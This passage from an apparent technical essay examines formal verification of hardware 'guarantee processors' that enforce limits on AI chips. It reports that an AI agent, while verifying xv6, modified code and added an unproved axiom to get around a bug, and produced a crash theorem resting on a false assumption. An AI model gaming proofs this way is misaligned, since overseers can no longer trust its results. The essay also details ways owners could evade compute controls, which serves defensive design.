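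The proofs don't cover clocks either. Ploix and colleagues assume that an interrupt stays active until the program clears it, and that a sleeping core wakes up within a limited time. A faulty timer could break either assumption and leave the rule checker asleep. Hardware proofs also express time in cycles, not seconds. If an owner could halve the guarantee processor's clock speed without slowing the AI chip, the chip would do twice as much work between checks. Granting a fixed number of operations avoids this problem, but doesn't help with licences that expire on a certain date.

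The store crosses at least one bus on its way to the interlock. A diagram from lowRISC shows that CHERI-Mocha has two. The core and its memory use a 64-bit bus that also carries capability tags, while simple devices such as the timer are on a 32-bit bus without tags. If the enable register were on the 32-bit bus, the bridge between the two would have to select the half of the 64-bit word that contained the 0. If it selected the other half, it could write a 1, and proofs about the core would not rule out this error because they do not describe the bridge.

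Both designs also need to keep devices with direct memory access away from the program's memory. Cheng and colleagues describe a simpler alternative to the IOMMU, the IOPMP, which checks each device's requests against a list of memory regions. Each region takes so much circuitry and power that some versions may support fewer than 20. That would seriously limit a general-purpose computer, but a guarantee processor might need only one region, closed to every device. A model checker could probably verify such a small filter. Someone would still have to show that every device's requests pass through it and that the start-up code turns it on.

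### The interlock and the AI chip's own reports

A 0 in the enable register stops the AI chip only if the wiring is right. The register's value after a reset is easy to get wrong. A reset to 0 keeps the chip off until the program gives permission, but if the register resets to 1, an owner can restart the guarantee processor to get the AI chip running again, and repeat this before each check.

The chip must also have no path around the interlock. Engineers could check this on the chip's full design by removing the interlock and searching for any remaining path from the outside to the computing units. The search would have to include the paths used for debugging, factory tests and power management. This check needs the AI chip's design files, so only the manufacturer or someone it trusts could perform it. If the interlock were on the network card, the search would find a path around it through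 NVLink.

The interlock also has to act faster than software can. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme for counting operations, the interlock sends its usage log before the data. The AI chip can keep computing while the data goes out, and the extra work could affect the end of the message, so the log includes an allowance for extra operations. If a chip has done 2,000 operations and the allowance is 100, the log records 2,100, and the interlock has to cut off the message if the count goes above that. This rule is part of the interlock's hardware, so it needs its own specification and proof.

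The count may be false if it comes from the AI chip's own counters. A program that correctly enforced a limit on a false count would still satisfy its specification, because the specification refers to the counter's reading and not to the work the chip did. Using several independent sources would make cheating harder, since an attacker would have to falsify all of them consistently.

Checking samples of the chip's work has a similar weakness. Petrie and Aarne warn that the checks can be mistimed and can miss internal state that the guarantee processor cannot access. For example, a chip rigged to pass might put the expected result in memory while the guarantee processor reads it, then replace it.

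A job can also use the results of a previous job without that earlier work being counted. To prevent this, the scheme turns each AI chip off at the start of a job for long enough to clear its memory. But no proof about the guarantee processor can show how long the memory chips keep their contents without power.

An owner could instead hide a half-trained model in what looks like ordinary training data. The interlock would record a hash of all incoming data, and an auditor would later confirm that people had produced the data or that its hash had existed for some time. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a chain of jobs would take at least 30 months to reach 10^27 operations if each job were limited to 10^26 operations and outside data were delayed by three months. A proof could show that the interlock records every hash and enforces the delay, but it would have to assume that the auditor's statement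 is true.

### Comparing the netlist with the RTL

A correct RTL design can still become an incorrect netlist. Chip companies routinely use a method called equivalence checking to check that the two match, but the published proofs stop at the RTL, so the netlist column of the coverage table contains only "Trusted".

Take the one-bit enable register. Let e be its current value, w be 1 when the program writes to it, and d be the value written. According to the RTL, its next value is:

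e′ = (w ∧ d) ∨ (¬w ∧ e)

The register takes the new value if there is a write and keeps the old one if there is not. Suppose the design software drops one connection while simplifying the logic, and the netlist computes:

e′ = (w ∧ d) ∨ e

The two formulas agree for seven of the eight possible inputs. They differ when the chip is running (e = 1) and the program writes a 0 (w = 1, d = 0). The RTL then gives 0 and the netlist gives 1, so the faulty circuit could start the chip but never stop it.

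An equivalence checker pairs each register in the RTL with one in the netlist. For each pair, it uses a solver to search for inputs that make their next values differ. Here the solver would return the faulty case. If the solver finds no difference for any register or output, and both circuits start in matching states, they will match in every later cycle. The checker only considers one cycle at a time, so this is usually far easier than proving that a core implements its ISA. The result also combines with the earlier proofs, so a netlist that matched Ibex's verified RTL would satisfy the Sail specification too.

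The size of the small cores should not be an obstacle. The lowRISC slides list Ibex at the equivalent of 57,000 simple logic gates, or 81,000 with physical memory protection, and CHERIoT-Ibex at 90,000. Difficulties arise mainly when design software moves logic across a register, because the registers then no longer pair up.

The check also normally leaves out the chip's test mode. Engineers usually add circuits that link a chip's registers into long chains, so that factory equipment can read and set them, and the checker compares the designs with this mode off. If an owner could turn it on, they could read a signing key out of the chip or put a 1 in the enable register. Checkers also tend not to examine the circuits inside memory blocks, and they ignore signal delays. Separate tools have to confirm that each signal arrives before the next clock cycle and that the final layout matches the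 netlist.

People must also trust the checker, which may come from the same company as the software that produced the netlist. Rival governments could run different checkers on the same files, much as they could each rerun the open-source Ibex proof. But they would need the netlist, which chip companies rarely publish.

### From the netlist to the finished chip

Equivalence checking compares two files, so it cannot check a manufactured chip against its layout, and a theorem about the design cannot establish that a particular chip follows it. Factory tests can find manufacturing defects but may miss a circuit that someone added on purpose. If a back door opens only when a certain 64-bit number appears on the bus, trying every possible number at a billion per second would take almost 600 years.

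Inspectors therefore have to examine the chips themselves. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the design of the guarantee processor and comparing it with physical scans of randomly selected chips. If someone has altered 1 percent of the chips, inspecting 300 at random gives a 95 percent chance of including at least one altered chip. If someone has altered only 100 in a million, the chance falls to 3 percent. Inspectors also have to recognise the alteration, which is harder if the attacker changed the chemical make-up of a few transistors but not their shapes.

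A hundred unrestricted AI chips would add little to a cluster of a million, but even one altered guarantee processor could do wider damage. In the encryption scheme, each guarantee processor holds the session keys of all the chips that send it data. Petrie and Aarne note that an attacker who compromised one processor could read those chips' messages or forge new ones. They suggest that each chip occasionally sign a record of what it has sent, using a private key that the other chips do not have.

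Another suggestion is to run some or all of the enforcement logic on an FPGA, whose regular structure might make alterations easier to spot. The owner of the design could also load different arrangements of the same logic, so that whoever planted a back door at the factory could not predict which circuit it would affect. However, the start-up hardware would have to authenticate the file containing the arrangement each time.

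Factory inspection cannot protect a chip from physical attacks after delivery. Every design assumes that the keys for signing licences and updates stay secret. Everyone also has to accept that the written rule matches its intended meaning.

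## The work needed to verify a whole guarantee processor

seL4 is the usual benchmark for the effort of verifying software. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its original proof took about 20 person-years and covered 8,700 lines of C, or about 435 lines per person-year. At that rate, a rule checker of 5,000 lines would take between 11 and 12 person-years. The comparison is rough, because kernels are unusually hard to verify and later teams can reuse some of the seL4 team's methods. Elsewhere in the stack, the CompCert, CHERI-MIPS and Morello proofs each took about three or four person-years, and some driver and hardware proofs took only months.

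Public accounts of later work on seL4 tend to say when it was finished, not how much labour it took. The second refinement for the real-time version came nearly four and a half years after the first. Ports can be harder than they look, as the seL4 Foundation's 2026 summit abstracts show. On 64-bit Arm, data from a virtual machine or a floating-point calculation can stay in the processor's registers after the kernel switches to another program, so Proofcraft needed new techniques to extend the security proofs. At first, adding time protection broke many of the existing correctness proofs, until researchers at UNSW rethought their approach.

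### Person-years and deadlines

Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take 10 to 40 person-years to design a guarantee processor as an open-source block that chip makers could add to their own products. Their plan for the block includes manufacturing, testing, red-teaming and auditing, but no formal proof. A proof that took as much work as seL4's would add between half and twice the work of the design.

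The block is only one part of their plan.

| Project | Estimated person-years |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 |
| Study of existing processors | 2–4 |
| Guarantee processor block | 10–40 |
| Language for describing AI workloads, with checks and tools | About 24 |
| Software that checks the rules | 4 for basic rules, 10 or more for sophisticated ones |

The whole plan would take roughly 50 to 90 person-years. The last two projects would produce much of the code a team would want to verify, and their estimates don't list proofs either.

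Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, because companies planned to build huge data centres between 2025 and 2030 and might still be using them for AI development long afterwards. That goal now looks out of reach for hardware built into the AI chip. They estimate that adding the new hardware to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that the previous generation would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful at the frontier, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers started in December 2026, they would finish displacing the older chips between mid-2030 and late 2034. New firmware or add-on parts could be ready in two to four years if they proved easy to integrate.

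These delays leave more time for some proofs than for others. Engineers can't change the core or the code in read-only memory after manufacture, so they must verify both before the design goes to the factory. They could ship a kernel and rule checker that have only had ordinary testing and install verified versions later, if the update service was sound from the start. A team short of time should therefore verify the core, the start-up code and the update service first. A verified core that can run seL4 is unlikely to arrive by 2027, since lowRISC's project to develop one runs until March 2028.

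### Which updates need new proofs

The cost of an update depends on what it changes.

| Update | What someone has to prove or check again |
|---|---|
| A new licence, or a new limit within a fixed range | Nothing, if the original proof covers every value in the range |
| A new list of approved signers | Nothing, if the update service's proof covers any list |
| New code in the rule checker | The rule checker |
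| A new driver, or new firmware inside a device | The driver, and perhaps the model of the device |
| A new program, or a new channel between programs | Whether the seL4 capabilities still comply with the policy |
| A new kernel version or setting | The kernel and its binary |
| A new core design | The core, for future chips only |

All but the last two leave the kernel and core proofs unchanged. The exception is a method like Parfait's, because it requires checking the circuit again after any code change.

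Some companies already want to separate updates in this way. In the seL4 Foundation's abstracts, Philipp Scholl of ABB, which makes control equipment for power grids and transport, describes a mechanism for updating less critical software on seL4 without disturbing the certified safety functions next to it. ABB wants to avoid recertifying everything whenever European law requires a security update.

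Updating the rules every ten minutes, as Davidad suggested, would mean up to 144 updates a day. Nobody could prove new code correct at that pace, so emergency rules would have to be sent as data, not code. A designer could define a small language for rules and verify the program that interprets it. The proof could show that evaluating any rule ends within a fixed number of steps and that no rule can grant more operations than a built-in maximum. A badly written rule could still block a permitted job, or allow a forbidden one to run up to that maximum.

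For less frequent updates, AI agents have already made proofs much easier to repair. The best evidence comes from xv6, the teaching operating system that Frans Kaashoek and Nickolai Zeldovich of MIT verified with AI agents in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. Their theorem is about the compiled binary, so even a small source change can move addresses and break proofs throughout the system. They updated the source 26 times. The typical repair took an agent 35 minutes and required two prompts from a person. The slowest took 12.2 hours because the new code contained an extra check and the specification also had to change.

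Repairs that fast would easily keep up with rules that change every three months, but not with ten-minute updates, because checking the finished xv6 proofs from scratch takes 81 minutes on a 24-core machine. A later version, for the theorem prover Lean, is about five times faster.

### AI-written proofs about operating systems

Davidad expects AI to make formal verification much cheaper and easier to scale, and thinks AI might already be able to do some of the work of verifying NVIDIA's drivers. Results from 2026 mostly support this view, though the early ones were mixed.

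In February, Zhang and colleagues tested a small, 7-billion-parameter language model on 660 theorems from seL4, after training it on other seL4 proofs. With up to 256 attempts at each theorem, it proved 341, or 52 percent. It did worse on the theorems that connect seL4's design to its C code, proving 13 of 46. The test was easier than writing a new proof, because the researchers gave the model the definitions and supporting lemmas that the human proof had used. Without them, its score on one set of 105 theorems fell from 57 to 24.

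*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) gives the example of an seL4 theorem about swapping two capabilities. The language models tested failed to prove it, even after several rounds of feedback from the prover.

By July, agents built on larger models were doing far better. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes a system that let Claude Opus 4.7 choose its own approach to each lemma but accepted only complete proofs. Without expert help, the system proved every lemma the researchers gave it, including all 318 in reglang, a Rocq library about regular languages. Earlier AI provers had proved barely one in eight of the reglang lemmas.

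In these tests, people had already decided what to prove, whereas the xv6 project started with only an idea and ended 102 days later with a theorem about the whole system. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code. If both researchers worked full time, the project took a little over half a person-year, about one thirty-sixth of the figure for seL4. The AI subscriptions cost less than $3,000, and the researchers also rented several computers.

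Unlike seL4's proofs, the xv6 proof covers several cores running at once. But it has no equivalent of seL4's confidentiality theorem, and it doesn't show that the system ever makes progress, so a kernel that froze would satisfy it.

The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, one of which would be serious in any processor that installs new rules. xv6 did not clear the core's cache of recent instructions after loading a new program, so the core could keep executing parts of an old program. A guarantee processor with this bug might apply part of an old rule after an update.

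The agents needed a lot of direction. Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed 6,058 mostly short prompts, about 160,000 words in total. The agents were good at proving a function correct once it had a clear specification, but they were bad at choosing useful abstractions. For the file system, they tried to reason directly about the contents of disk blocks and got stuck until the researchers made them define files and directories first.

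One agent modified the xv6 code and added an unproved axiom to get around the effects of a bug it had not noticed. The agents also produced a theorem about crashes that was worthless because it assumed the disk returned to its original contents at every restart. The agents had recorded this problem in a long design document, which the researchers had not read in full. A similar theorem about a licensing program might assume that the saved usage count went back to zero at every restart, and so would not show that the count survived a power cut.

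There seems to be no AI-written proof on this scale for a compiler or a processor's RTL, but RTL looks like a promising target. The CHERIoT-Ibex team had to find nearly all its invariants by hand. An AI agent could safely suggest any number of invariants, because the model checker would reject the false ones.

AI may also help combine proofs written in different provers. After finishing the xv6 proof in Rocq, the researchers asked an agent to move all of it to Lean. This took far less supervision than the original work and exposed an error in the tool that translates the Sail model of RISC-V into Lean. If agents could also move seL4's Isabelle proofs and CompCert's Rocq proofs into one prover, a team could check its whole argument there. That would remove one of the main obstacles to running seL4 on a verified core, but nobody has yet shown that agents can move those proofs.

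### ARIA's change of direction

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which commissioned the 2025 flexHEG reports, also runs a programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme's director at the time, Davidad, had planned to spend £18 million on a team to develop specialised machine learning for verification. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) says he cancelled the plan that November because general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire many of the needed abilities anyway.

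The money went instead to an open-source toolkit for mathematical modelling and proof, which grew to include software and hardware verification. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan from May 2026, Ammann gives a second reason for the change. The programme had hoped for international agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers", which now seemed less likely to come in time. A guarantee processor for international agreements would face much the same political problem.

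The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI* lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each defending team. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), has a separate track for a red team. Davidad's preferred demonstration in 2025 was a verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. Some of that work could be useful for a guarantee processor's network code.

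Ammann lists verifying processors and verifying firmware against hardware models as possible applications, but does not name any secure-hardware project that the programme funds. The programme is due to end in late 2027. CHERI-Mocha, the UK project closest to a guarantee processor, is funded by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and Innovate UK, according to lowRISC.

### Specifications, device models and finished chips

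As AI takes over the search for proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to understand and audit. For xv6, the agents wrote about 1.27 million lines of Rocq, but the meaning of the main theorem depends on only about 4,600 lines of definitions, plus 21,000 lines of the Sail model. An auditor can ignore nearly all the rest because Rocq checks it.

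About 1,600 of the 4,600 lines define the theorem's conclusion, mostly what a few simple commands may print on the screen. A rule for AI chips would need to define much vaguer things, such as what counts as training. Petrie and Aarne want later versions of the rule-checking software to recognise reinforcement learning and confirm that developers ran safety tests properly. An AI agent could draft these definitions and check them for loopholes, but governments would still have to agree on them.

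Device models also need people who can compare them with real hardware. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 tests of their machine model against an emulator, a commercial RISC-V board and a simulation of the CVA6 core, and found 35 discrepancies. Many were harmless, but their disk model handled requests strictly in order, while the emulator sometimes reordered them. Their driver proof, though valid, therefore applied to a disk that behaved differently from the emulator's, and they had to change both the model and the proof.

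They also found a mistake in the official Sail model. When one core deleted a page-table entry, another core could accidentally restore it while recording that a program had used the page. A processor built to match the model could have restored a program's access to the enable register after the kernel had removed it. The researchers noticed the error only because they could not complete a proof about page tables, and the model's developers agreed it was real.

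A guarantee processor would need similar tests for its usage counter, interlock and encryption engine. Engineers could run them on a simulation of the RTL before manufacture, then repeat them on the finished chips to see whether the silicon behaves differently. AI-written proofs would not remove the need for these tests or for physical inspection of chips. They also would not shorten the years it takes for new chips to replace old ones.
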